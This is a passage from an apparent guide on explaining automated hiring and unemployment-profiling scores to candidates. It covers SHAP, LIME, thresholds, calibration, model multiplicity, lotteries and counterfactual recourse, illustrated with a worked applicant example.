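When the baseline is a population, a chart should start from the figure the software used, either the average of all applicants' scores or the score of an applicant with average values, and describe it correctly. The two usually differ because the conversion from log-odds to probability does not follow a straight line.

### A faster approximation in Flanders

Four features form 16 possible sets, but the 26 variables of the Swedish tool would form 67 million. For larger models, developers therefore need to either sample the orders or use a shortcut based on the model's structure. TreeSHAP is one such shortcut for models built from decision trees, such as the random forest that the Flemish employment service uses to predict whether clients will find lasting work. Researchers compared TreeSHAP with TreeInterpreter on the Flemish model. TreeInterpreter is even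 faster but lacks some of the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values.

TreeInterpreter follows a person's path down each tree. Each point on the path has an average outcome for the past cases that reached it. When a split changes that average, the method credits the change to the feature used in the split. It then averages each feature's credits over all the trees.

Suppose a tree gives candidates with both a forklift licence and warehouse experience a 60% chance of success, and everyone else a 0% chance. If each of the four combinations was equally common in the past, the overall average is 15%. The tree splits on the licence first, and candidates with a licence have an average chance of 30%, so the licence gets 15 points. The split on experience then raises the chance from 30% to 60%, so experience gets 30 points. Both conditions are equally necessary, but experience gets twice the credit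 because it comes later in the tree. Shapley values would give each of them 22.5 points.

In a forest, different trees split in different orders, so such distortions can partly cancel out. On the Flemish model, the approximation gave insights very similar to TreeSHAP's and explained the predictions about as well, with much less computation. A service with many clients could therefore show caseworkers the contributions during an interview without switching to a less accurate model. The result may not hold for other forests or data, so a service whose model has a few deep trees, or features that matter mainly in combination, would need to repeat the comparison.

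The Flemish analysis also found that clients' behaviour on the service's website was among the key predictors. It uses clicks as a stand-in for motivation and the intensity of the job search, which are both hard to measure. But the label on a chart should be "vacancies you opened on our website", because that is what the service recorded. Someone who looks for work through friends or on another site could reasonably dispute the label "low motivation".

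### LIME: fit a simple model nearby

LIME, the method used for the Swedish letters, uses a small linear model to approximate the original model around one case. For Ana, it would work as follows.

1. Create many artificial candidates by varying Ana's values.
2. Have the original model score each of them.
3. Give more weight to the candidates who most resemble Ana.
4. Fit a linear model to those scores, usually with only a few features, and report its coefficients.

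In symbols, the linear model is g(x) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and the method chooses its coefficients to minimise

Σ πᵢ × ( f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ) )²

f(xᵢ) is the original model's score for artificial candidate i. The weight πᵢ shrinks with distance from Ana, commonly as exp(−dᵢ²/w²), where dᵢ is the distance and w sets the neighbourhood's width. An extra term or a fixed limit keeps the number of features small.

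If the neighbourhood around Ana is very narrow, the coefficients approach the slopes of her probability at that point. Each slope is the feature's weight times 0.235 (0.378 × 0.622). This gives about 4.7 points per year of experience and about −1.2 points per month since her last job. These rates do not measure how far she is from other applicants. SHAP's −4.9 for experience is similar in size only because Ana has one year less than the average applicant. If the average were nine years, SHAP's figure would be far more negative, but the slope would not change.

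The widely used software for LIME complicates this by sorting numerical features into ranges by default. It then reports how the score changes when a candidate is inside a range, such as three to five years of experience, rather than outside it. This reintroduces a baseline, the artificial candidates outside the range, which few displays mention. Developers should check which kind of coefficient they have before writing an explanation of it. Repeated LIME runs can also give different results for the same person, and LIME and SHAP often rank features differently.

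LIME shows whether each feature raised or lowered the score. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a job seeker with a 20% chance of finding work, for whom LIME might attribute +0.4 points to age and −0.3 to education. The Swedish letters were so misleading because they omitted the direction of each contribution, even though LIME provides it.

### Group features that measure the same thing

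Suppose the employer's database records Ana's gap twice, as months since her last job and as months registered as unemployed. Both figures are ten for her and four for the average applicant. A model could divide the old weight of −0.05 equally between them. Her score would stay the same, but the chart would show two contributions of −0.15 instead of one of −0.3. Experience, at −0.2, would now rank above both. A reader looking for the main reason for her score would get a different answer because of how the employer stores its data.

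When features are related, the contributions also depend on how the method fills in values it has not yet revealed. One option is to draw them from the baseline population without regard to the person's other values, which can produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of experience. The model has learned nothing about such people, but its scores for them still enter the average. The alternative is to draw only values that plausibly go with those already revealed, but then a feature can receive credit without being in the model. If the employer also knew Ana's age, and age exactly predicted experience among applicants, this approach would split her −0.2 for experience into −0.1 for experience and −0.1 for age, even though the model has no weight for age.

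That could seriously confuse a candidate. Someone who read "your age lowered your score" in a letter would conclude that the employer had put age into its model. The first option is safer for explaining what the model used, provided that somebody checks how often it creates impossible combinations. An auditor looking for features that stand in for age may prefer the second.

Grouping related features avoids much of the difficulty. The method reveals all the features in a group together, so it never combines half of Ana's employment history with half of someone else's. In an additive model like the one that scores Ana, a group's contribution is the sum of its features' contributions. This may not hold in a model with interactions, so developers should compute the group's contribution directly.

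Alidaee and colleagues show how this works with real applicants. The hiring platform they studied gives everyone the same 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot. There are six questions on each of seven domains: commitment to work, emotional control, rule adherence, ethics, collaboration, diligence and safety. The platform also computes a composite score for every domain from the six answers, so a single trait enters the model seven times and there are 49 features in all. Separate bars would scatter one trait across seven of them. The researchers therefore grouped the features by domain and divided each predicted chance of staying beyond 90 days as follows:

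prediction = average prediction + sum of seven domain contributions

To estimate the contributions, they filled in the domains not yet revealed with answers from actual applications, using 500 random draws per domain and application. They drew these domains jointly to preserve the relationships among them. Grouping also makes a candidate's chart easier to understand, since "collaboration" means more to most people than a single questionnaire item.

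The researchers had no access to the models the platform ran, so they rebuilt them for three employers. Averaged across the three, collaboration mattered most, moving predictions by 3.65, 4.15 and 4.72 percentage points, though emotional control mattered slightly more for the first employer, at 3.76 points. These figures average the size of each contribution over 172,242 applications, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, so they describe how a model behaves in general. They don't show whether collaboration helped or hurt a particular person, and putting them in a letter under "in your case" would repeat the Swedish mistake. Contributions aren't advice either, because a positive one doesn't mean that a higher score on the trait would improve retention.

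Their baseline would also need to change before anyone used it to explain individual scores. All three models share one reference population, which suits a comparison between employers. But more than two thirds of the applications in that population went to the third employer, a clothing chain whose applicants were on average nine years younger than the first employer's. Someone applying for a warehouse job at the first employer would be compared mostly with people who wanted to work in a shop.

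### Draw the chart

A bar chart suits contributions because each has a size and a direction, and together they add up to a known total. Ana's chart could show the following contributions, with negative amounts to the left of a centre line and positive amounts to the right.

| What the system recorded | Average applicant for this vacancy | Effect on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the required skills | 70% | −7.4 points |
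| 10 months since last job | 4 months | −7.4 points |
| 4 years of experience | 5 years | −4.9 points |
| 30-minute commute | 25 minutes | −2.4 points |
| Score: 37.8 out of 100 | 59.9 out of 100 | −22.1 points |

Each bar should have a plus or minus sign and a label that states the direction in words, such as "Raised your risk". The example chart in Räz uses orange for features that raise the score and blue for those that lower it, which is clear to a developer. But the Swiss score measures the risk of long-term unemployment, so a higher score is worse, and a job seeker might easily mistake a long orange bar for good news. The label prevents this misreading and still works when the chart is printed in black and white.

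Each feature's contribution should be shown in the same unit as the score the reader sees. Few job seekers can interpret −0.3 log-odds, but −7.4 points on a score out of 100 is easy to understand. If the software calculates contributions in log-odds, the developer should have it recompute them on the probability scale, because values converted one at a time may not add up.

The chart should show Ana's recorded values beside the bars so that she can check them. It should also show the baseline's values, so that she can see why a feature counted against her and is less likely to mistake a comparison for a judgement of her. For example, her ten months is long compared with the baseline's four, but would be short compared with fourteen.

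In Berman's proposed wording for a readable Swedish model, good labour-market conditions where the person lives reduce their need for support by three points, a "relatively long" period of unemployment adds five and the search for part-time work adds two. This wording gives the direction and units of each contribution, but not the number of days unemployed or the group the person is being compared with. "You have been unemployed for 240 days; the average for people registered with us is 150" would provide both (the figures are invented).

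A chart for a job seeker should have few bars, but leaving out terms can mislead. Räz's example shows the 15 largest terms and the constant, while the full model has 57 features and 30 pairs. The 72 terms left out could together outweigh those shown. A final bar for "everything else" keeps the total correct, but it can still hide large contributions that cancel out, such as +5 and −5. Caseworkers should therefore have the complete list at hand, and anyone who asks should be able to see it. Bars for pairs of features need plain labels, because most readers won't understand "age & previous contributions".

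Using fewer features in the model is often better than leaving some out of the chart. Räz found that the explainable boosting machine performed almost as well with 45 features as with 57. With only five features and a couple of feature pairs, its AUC was still just below 0.74, compared with about 0.77 for the full version on the same test year. That loss is larger than the gap between the full version and the best opaque model, and a service would have to decide whether to accept it. With the smaller model, a job seeker could see every feature that affected the score, and the service would have to collect and check far less information about them.

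## Show the threshold and how close the candidate came

A contribution chart can account for Ana's whole score without showing why she missed the shortlist. She scored 0.378, and the threshold was 0.40. A threshold of 0.35 would have put her on the shortlist, and her chart would have been the same. The threshold is a policy choice, so the explanation has to state it separately and give the reason for it.

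### Fixed thresholds, places and rankings

An organisation sets a fixed threshold in advance and applies it to everyone, so whether a candidate passes does not depend on who else applies. If a thousand stronger candidates apply for Ana's vacancy, a person who scores 0.41 still passes.

To set a threshold by capacity, the organisation sorts the scores and chooses the one that admits as many people as there are places. With a ranking cut-off, it takes a fixed number of the highest scorers, such as the top ten, without naming a score. Within one pool of applicants and without ties, the two methods select the same people, because the top ten are everyone who scores at least as high as the tenth. In both cases, a person's outcome depends on who else applied.

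Suppose Ana's employer has ten interviews to offer and no fixed threshold. These are invented scores from the middle of a list of 60 applicants:

| Rank | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 (Ana) | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.378 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

If two people above Ana withdraw, she moves up to tenth place and gets an interview with the same CV and score. If five stronger candidates apply on the last day, the person at 0.47 drops to eleventh and loses the interview. Telling Ana that she "scored below the required 0.40" would be misleading, because that cutoff was set only when the list closed. It is accurate to tell her, "We had ten interviews for 60 applicants, and you ranked twelfth." She can't check this without seeing other people's scores, so the employer should keep the closed list for an auditor.

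A service may use last year's scores and this year's budget to calculate the threshold that will fill its places, then keep that threshold fixed for months. The outcome then depends on earlier job seekers' scores, so the explanation should give the date of the calculation.

### Why 0.40?

One way to justify a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let B be what the employer gains from interviewing a suitable candidate and C what it loses by interviewing an unsuitable one. If the score p is the true chance that a candidate is suitable, an interview is worthwhile when

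p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

A threshold of 0.40 therefore implies that B is 1.5 times C. An employer who thought a suitable candidate was worth four times the cost of a wasted interview would set the threshold at 0.20 and invite Ana. Neither B nor C is in the model, so no analysis of its features could recover them.

Public services more often start from the budget when setting a threshold. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of this approach on German administrative records. They trained models on unemployment spells from 2010 to 2015 to predict which would last more than a year, then applied the models to 89,710 spells that began in 2016. About 11,500 of these lasted more than a year.

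With their best model, gradient boosting, a service that helped the 10% at highest risk would select about 9,000 spells. Some 37% of these would become long-term, making up 29% of all long-term cases. Helping the top 25% would reach 58% of long-term cases, but only 30% of the selected spells would become long-term. About one in four of the roughly 13,500 extra places would go to someone who would otherwise have stayed unemployed for over a year. Whoever controls the budget would have to decide whether that is worth paying for.

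The threshold also changes which groups get help. The researchers compared the two high-risk policies with one modelled on Austria's that helps the middle 50%. The table shows the differences in the share selected, in percentage points, for the gradient boosting model.

| Who gets help | Non-German minus German | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% of risk scores | −6 | +3 |
| Highest 25% | −12 | +7 |
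| Middle 50% | +23 | −3 |

The model did not use nationality or gender as features, and its scores were the same in all three rows. A non-German job seeker who asked why German neighbours got help more often would need an explanation of the policy. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, a shorter follow-up by Kern, Bach and colleagues, adds that the high-risk policies more often miss foreign-born people who later become long-term unemployed. Part of the gap therefore comes from prediction error rather than a real difference in risk.

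The number of places is also a choice. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) used German records to compare the value of adding places with the value of improving predictions. Most of the gain from prediction came from one group of features, the job seeker's past dealings with the employment agency. For illustration, they assumed that adding a group of features costs as much as expanding capacity by five percentage points. On that assumption, an agency should first collect the most informative features and then spend its money on places. So "we had no places left" is an accurate reason for a refusal, but it results from an earlier decision about capacity that people can question.

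### Two thresholds in Austria

The Austrian AMS tool sorted clients into three groups using two thresholds, one for the chance of work within seven months and the other for the chance over two years. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the developers' own method paper, defines the high group as clients with a seven-month chance above 66% and the low group as those with a two-year chance below 25%. A client at exactly 66% was therefore in the middle group, although some later descriptions put that client in the high one. A written rule should state which group a client exactly at the threshold belongs to.

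The paper prints an example equation for the short-term prediction, which makes it possible to follow a client to the threshold. Take an Austrian man of 45 with an apprenticeship, a background in production work and steady employment apart from one short spell of unemployment. His log-odds are

0.10 (constant) − 0.13 (age 30–49) + 0.28 (apprenticeship) + 0.17 (production) + 0.65 (one earlier spell) − 0.34 (type of district) = 0.73

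This gives a chance of 67% and puts him in the high group, which gets little help because the service expects people in it to find work anyway. For a woman with the same record, the equation subtracts 0.14, so her chance is 64%. This puts her in the middle group, where she is more likely to get training. At the lower threshold, the same kind of deduction could push a woman out of the middle group, and she could lose that training. In both cases it is true that being a woman lowered her score, but she can't tell from that alone whether the deduction helped or hurt her.

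The man's score is 67%, about one point above the threshold. Every feature in the model is a category, so a small change in his circumstances can shift his score a lot. On his fiftieth birthday, it would fall to 54%.

The equation is also relevant to the dispute over whether the tool used regression. Holl and colleagues describe a regression, then suggest improving its predictions with the observed success rate of people who share the same combination of characteristics. Both accounts of the tool may therefore have a basis in its design.

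Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, counted 96 models in the system: two predictions for each of four populations at twelve points in a spell of unemployment. They objected that a single percentage point could decide whether somebody got full support, and that the developers gave no guidance for such cases. They also found two explanations for the thresholds, so a client who asked why one was set at 25% could have been given either. They interpreted the method paper to mean that the developers chose the thresholds to maximise the sum of two rates, the share of successes and the share of failures that the model predicted correctly. The AMS later said that it had chosen the thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in the middle group, where people would still get help.

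The second answer is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't remove the errors. Among some 440,000 cases with complete records, the tool rated the person's prospects as low in 4% at the start of the spell, and 85% of those predictions were right. In the remaining 15%, roughly 2,600 cases, the person found six months' work within two years.

Caseworkers could correct some of this because they normally had the final say. AMS (2020), a set of training slides for staff, lists two exceptions. Caseworkers did not decide the group when a fixed rule, such as the one on age, set it, or when a separate "perspective check" disagreed with them.

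### A line, a distribution and a slider

The simplest display for a candidate is a line from 0 to 100 with her score and the threshold marked on it. Ana's would show her score at 37.8 and the threshold at 40, with a caption such as "We invited everyone who scored 40 or more. The hiring team set this threshold on 3 March, expecting to interview about ten people." An AMS client would have needed two lines, because the thresholds applied to different predictions. Each line would also have needed labels for what happens on either side of the threshold, since a higher score could mean less help.

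A histogram of all applicants' scores, with Ana's bar and the threshold marked, shows how many people are in the gap between them, which a line doesn't. Ana is 0.022 short, and in the list above only two people are between her and tenth place. With 2,400 applications, the average for a pymetrics position, and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 53 people would be in the same gap. For a small pool, the bars should be wide enough that she can't work out the score of someone she knows.

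People who set or audit a threshold need to see what happens when it moves. Google Research's *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the public to an early model for this, the interactive page *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt. The page shows invented loan applicants as dots, dark for those who would repay and light for those who would default. The reader drags a threshold along the credit scores and watches the number of correct decisions and the bank's profit change. A repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, so the most profitable threshold may not be the one with the most correct decisions.

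The page then splits the applicants into a blue and an orange group that are equally likely to repay but have differently distributed scores. The reader can try four policies:

- The most profitable pair of thresholds holds the blue group to a higher standard.
- One threshold for everybody gives the orange group fewer loans.
- Lending to the same share of each group puts blue applicants who would repay at a disadvantage.
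- "Equal opportunity" sets the thresholds so that the same share of those who would repay get a loan in each group. It is almost as profitable as lending to equal shares.

A hiring version could list the people who would be added or removed when the threshold changes. Lowering Ana's threshold from 0.40 to 0.37 would add three candidates, with scores of 0.39, 0.378 and 0.37. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about one of the three would be suitable.

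Error rates are harder to show for hiring than for invented loans. Calculating the share of suitable people a threshold excludes requires knowing which of the excluded people were suitable, but an employer only sees how the people it hired turned out. If the slider uses recruiters' past judgements instead, its errors should be labelled "disagreements with recruiters". Employment services are better placed because they can see who later found work, although their help will have affected some of those outcomes.

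### How close is 0.022?

Whether 0.022 is a small distance depends on how much the score would vary if someone produced it again. Ana's regression returns 0.378 every time it receives the same four values. But the employer could have trained it on a slightly different sample of past cases, or the software that reads CVs could have counted her skills differently. (Scores from language models can vary even for an identical CV.)

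Suppose that repeating these steps many times gives normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.378 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Ana is then 0.022 / 0.03 = 0.73 standard deviations below the threshold, and she would pass about 23% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, she would pass only about 1% of the time, and a recruiter could treat the result as settled. The uncertainty also affects candidates who passed, since someone at 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.03 would fail about 37% of the time.

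A display can show this as a band around the mark. About 95% of Ana's repeated scores would fall between 0.32 and 0.44, a range that includes the threshold. The band is most useful to recruiters, who could read every application that scores between 0.36 and 0.44 in person. Those candidates would pass roughly 9% to 91% of the time. The caption has to specify what was varied, because a band from retraining doesn't account for a wrong date on the CV or biased labels in the training data.

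Even if a candidate's score never varied, it would still be uncertain whether that candidate is suitable. A model is calibrated if its scores match the share of candidates who turn out to be suitable, so about 38 of every 100 candidates who score 0.38 are suitable, compared with about 40 of every 100 who score 0.40. The threshold therefore separates groups that differ by about two suitable candidates in a hundred. Nobody can tell from the scores which candidates in either group are suitable.

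Calibration needs a separate test because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but push many more people below a fixed threshold, though a ranking cut-off would still select the same ten. To test calibration, a developer can take past candidates who scored around 0.38 and count how many were suitable. With 200 such candidates, the observed share could easily be off by six or seven points. Estimating it to within about two points, roughly the gap between Ana and the threshold, takes about 2,000 candidates. Few employers have that many past cases in so narrow a range, so they should be wary of telling a candidate that she has "a 38% chance".

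### Equally good models, different lists

Besides retraining on different data, a developer could have picked another type of model that predicts just as well but gives some individuals different results. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, measured it on the same German records by dividing the number of spells that two models both flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged.

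The random forest and gradient boosting models performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.764 and 0.770. When each flagged its top 10%, about 9,000 people, 65% of those flagged by either model were flagged by both. About 1,900 people on each list were missing from the other. At the top 25%, the overlap rose to 81%. A plain logistic regression agreed less with the others, but it also predicted worse, which may explain some of the disagreement.

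The choice of model could also change the main reason a job seeker receives, even if each explanation is faithful to its model. Age was the most important feature in both tree-based models, while the regressions relied more on past unemployment and employment.

According to earlier work summarised in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), this kind of disagreement tends to be greatest near the threshold and to affect minority groups more. It may still be milder than the number of possible models suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of criminal justice data, found that the amount of conflict depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and that many good models can exist with little conflict. An employer can measure the disagreement by training several models and counting the applicants whose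 result changes. Where a recruiter makes the final decision, it is also unclear whether different scores would change that decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has generally not tested this.

### Ties and lots

If the scores can't reliably separate Ana from the person in tenth place, the employer could treat them as tied. If interview places aren't limited, it can invite everyone whose band includes the threshold. With only ten interviews to offer, it needs another way to choose between them.

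*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues for a weighted lottery. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a claim to a scarce good is owed at least a chance of it, and that a slightly stronger claim shouldn't reduce a weaker one to nothing. The paper also argues that if many employers use the same vendor's model, a strict cut-off can reject the same people at every employer, while separate draws would give them a chance of being selected by at least one.

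Brad Hooker objects that a lottery would be very unfair if somebody with a tiny claim beat somebody with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues accept this and propose limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. In one version, half the places go to the highest scorers, and the next-highest scorers, equal in number to the total places, enter a lottery for the rest. In Ana's case, the top five would get interviews outright, and ranks six to fifteen would enter a lottery for the other five, with chances weighted by score. Ana would have about a 48% chance. The person in sixth place, who would be certain of an interview without the lottery, would have about a 56% chance. If the scores are calibrated, the employer would interview roughly one fewer suitable candidate for every six shortlists.

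The loss was also small on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. A service that helped the 25% at highest risk would have chosen correctly about 63% of the time, and this kind of draw lowered the figure by 0.8 points. Another version retrains the model several times, admits everyone who qualifies every time, and weights the others in the draw by how often they qualify. With a random forest, it allocated about a third of the places by lot and lost only 0.2 points. Ana's weight under such a scheme would be her 23%.

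People affected by these decisions may not want them made at random. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which choosing at random was the least popular of six ways to settle a disagreement between two equally good models. Respondents preferred to leave such cases to a human expert and also disliked the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the other. Jain and colleagues reply that human judgement is also inconsistent, and that its errors fall on marginalised groups more often than the errors of a properly designed draw do.

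A different objection is that a lottery among near-ties reaches too few people. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that ten jobs can be filled from 25 qualified applicants in more than 3.2 million equally good ways. Equally accurate models may produce only a narrow range of these selections, because they learn from the same data and can all underrate the same qualified people. Those people score well below the cut-off, so a draw among near-ties doesn't help them. A draw also needs limits on which scores qualify, and somebody will always fall just outside them.

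If the employer does draw lots, its letter to Ana has to give the draw as the reason she wasn't given an interview, because her skills and her ten-month gap explain only why she was in the draw. The letter could say, "Your score was close enough to put you in a draw of ten people for five interviews. Your name was not drawn."

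## State why a candidate was excluded and what would change the result

Unless Ana lost a draw, the employer first has to find out which step excluded her. A hard filter may have removed her before scoring, or the software may have misread her CV. Her score may have been too low, other candidates may have filled the shortlist, or a recruiter may have turned her down. For each step, the employer can ask whether she would have gone through if only that step had gone differently. This test fails when two steps would each have excluded her, because changing only one would still leave her excluded, so the letter then needs to give both reasons.

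### Five kinds of exclusion

| What happened | What a truthful sentence contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hard filter | The requirement, the answer that failed it, and the fact that there was no score | "This job requires a forklift licence. You answered that you don't have one, so we did not score your application." |
| Missing or misread data | The item, and the value the system used instead | "We could not read the dates of your last job, so the system counted no experience." |
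| Score below the threshold | The score, the threshold and who set it | "You scored 37.8. The hiring team decided to invite everyone who scored 40 or more." |
| Full shortlist | The number of places and applicants, and the candidate's rank | "You ranked twelfth of 60 applicants for ten interviews." |
| Human decision | Who decided, and that person's own reason | "A recruiter read your application and preferred candidates who had led a team." |

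A yes/no "kill question" excludes candidates based on their answers, which may be mistaken or soon out of date. A candidate may misread the question, or truthfully answer "no" a few days before her forklift test, so the letter should quote both the question and the answer. Software that stops at the first failed filter records only one reason. If Ana lacked both a licence and a safety certificate but the letter mentioned only the licence, she might pay for an expensive course and then be rejected again. The employer should run every filter so that the letter can list every reason, even though one failure is enough to exclude her.

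A candidate who passes a filter is then scored and can still miss the shortlist. Suppose Ana had been excluded because she had no forklift licence. With a licence, she would still have scored 0.378 and missed the shortlist, so "you need a forklift licence" would have been true but poor advice. An employer that holds the data can calculate that score and tell her what it is.

The way software handles missing data can decide the outcome, and few people know the rule it follows. If the software can't read Ana's employment dates and counts no experience, she scores 0.214, but if it fills the gap with the average applicant's five years, she scores 0.426 and gets an interview. Wilson (2026), in *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?*, reports a proposal by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky that the tool give candidates the reasons they seem a poor fit and let them respond before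 the decision becomes final. This would catch such errors in time, which matters because a correction helps much less once ten other people have accepted interviews.

When a recruiter turns a candidate down, the feature contributions to the model's score can't replace the recruiter's reason. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a person may misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one. If the employer didn't record the recruiter's reason, it has to ask the recruiter or admit that it has none to give.

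### The smallest change that would have been enough

If the score was below the threshold, the letter can also give a counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different to change the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed counterfactuals for explaining automated decisions. Ideally, a counterfactual changes the person's values as little as possible, though the paper adds that giving several different ones is often more informative. An employer can find them by trying different inputs, so they also work for models whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

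Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. They call a person's ability to change a model's decision "recourse". For a score with a threshold, the problem is

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) ≥ t and a ∈ A(x)

Here x stands for the person's feature values, a for the change to them, f for the score and t for the threshold. A(x) is the set of changes the person could feasibly make, and the cost function measures how hard each change is to make.

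For Ana, the threshold of 0.40 corresponds to log-odds of −0.405. She has −0.5, so any change that adds at least 0.095 is enough:

3.0 × a₁ + 0.2 × a₂ − 0.05 × a₃ − 0.02 × a₄ ≥ 0.095

The four terms are the changes in her share of required skills, years of experience, months since her last job and minutes of commuting.

| Change, with everything else the same | Added log-odds | New score | Enough? |
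|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the ten required skills instead of six | +0.30 | 0.450 | Yes |
| Five years of experience instead of four | +0.20 | 0.426 | Yes |
| Eight months since last job instead of ten | +0.10 | 0.401 | Yes |
| 25-minute commute instead of 30 | +0.10 | 0.401 | Yes |
| Nine months since last job instead of ten | +0.05 | 0.389 | No |

Deciding which of these changes is smallest requires a common scale for skills, years, months and minutes. The usual method divides each change by how much the feature typically varies in the training data. Suppose experience varies by two years and gaps by three months. One more year of experience then counts as 0.5 and a gap two months shorter counts as 0.67, so the extra year is the smaller change. At an employer whose applicants' experience varies by only one year, the extra year counts as 1, so the shorter gap is the smaller change. Barocas,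 Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how much money, effort or time a change would take.

The feasible set leaves out changes that nobody can make, such as getting younger. It allows some changes in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Ana can't shorten a gap that has already happened, but "eight months instead of ten" still belongs in her letter because it shows how correcting her record could change the result. If the system missed a short contract that ended eight months ago, adding it would put her on the shortlist.

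Sometimes no feasible change would get a candidate shortlisted, and the method of Ustun and colleagues can be used to prove this for linear models. A higher threshold makes it more likely. With all ten skills, Ana would score 0.668 and still miss a threshold of 0.70. If a linear model uses only features people can change and doesn't give everyone the same result, everyone has some way to reach the shortlist, but adding a single unchangeable feature can leave some people with none. Before adopting a model, an employer can run the method on past applicants and count how many of those rejected would have had no way to reach the shortlist.

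### Contributions are not advice

Advice should come from the search rather than the contribution chart, because the chart doesn't show how a candidate's score responds when her own values change. Ana's ten-month gap contributes +0.2 because the chart compares it with the fourteen-month gap of the typical long-term job seeker. Shortening her gap would always raise her score, and two months less would be enough for the shortlist. From the chart alone, she could wrongly conclude that the gap is a strength, or even that a longer one would be better.

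With her model, a reader can correct the mistake by dividing +0.2 by the difference of −4 months, which gives the weight of −0.05 per month. A more flexible model may not allow this. Suppose such a model scores people with no experience at 0.2, those with four years at 0.6 and those with eight at 0.5, and the score keeps falling after that. Eight years of experience contribute +0.3 compared with none, but a ninth year would lower the score.

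Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem arises more generally. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own part. For any contribution such a method could report, and any way the score could behave near the person's value for that feature, some sufficiently flexible model produces both. Someone who knows only the contribution therefore can't, in general, predict better than chance whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. The theorem does not apply to linear models, so the change of sign in Ana's case comes from the baseline alone.

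The problem described by the theorem also appears in models people actually train. When Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which uses only inputs close to the person's values, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably. They recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. That can take thousands of runs for a complicated model but only a handful for Ana's.

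*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measured how often a list of important features gives people nothing to act on. In one of its loan data sets, a logistic regression refused 56.1% of 5,842 people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have changed the result through one feature, 36.8% needed at least two changes together, and 22.2% had no way to change it. When each person's four most important features were listed, no feature could have changed the result by itself in 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists. Removing unchangeable features first lowered these figures only to 70.3% and 76.8%. The shares differed between data sets and shouldn't be applied to hiring, but they show that leaving out unchangeable features such as age is not enough to turn a list of important features into advice.

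Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness, the share of possible changes to a feature that would produce the desired result. Of the 30 whole-minute commutes shorter than Ana's, 26 would put her on the shortlist, which gives a responsiveness of 0.87. But she would probably have to move house to shorten her commute. The measure accounts only for the limits built into it and, like LIME, does not show whether she can afford to move.

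### What the person would actually have to do

Barocas and colleagues argue that even a correct counterfactual describes a change in a database, and that the person has to find a real action that matches it. Actions usually affect several features at once. While Ana learns a seventh skill, the months since her last job keep adding up. If she takes a four-month course, the new skill adds 0.3 to her log-odds and the extra months subtract 0.2, which leaves her just over the threshold at 0.401. A five-month course leaves her below it at 0.389. She could therefore be told, correctly, "With seven skills you would have scored 0.450", learn the seventh skill, and still score below the threshold. A temporary job would reset the months since her last job to zero and bring her score to at least 0.500.

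A short explanation can also mislead by omitting features. If the letter mentions only skills, Ana may learn a new skill but also move to a cheaper flat 50 minutes from the job. Her score would then fall to 0.354. She needs to know which values must stay the same for the advice to hold.

The difficulty of a change also differs from person to person. An evening course may be easy for one candidate and impossible for another who looks after small children. To choose the best advice for each candidate, the employer would have to know about their family, health and plans. Barocas and colleagues see this as a paradox, because advice meant to respect people's autonomy would require intruding on their private lives. Offering several options avoids most of this intrusion. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the same reason for keeping counterfactuals out of formal decision letters and suggests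 that job seekers ask the system their own questions, such as "What if I move to Stockholm?"

In some models, changing a feature in the right direction helps only up to a point. Cheon and colleagues found a loan applicant who was using 99% of the available credit. One of their models would have approved this person at 66% but not at 55%, so the advice "Reduce your credit use" would have needed to give a range to be useful. Ana's model can't have this problem because each of its features always pushes the score in the same direction.

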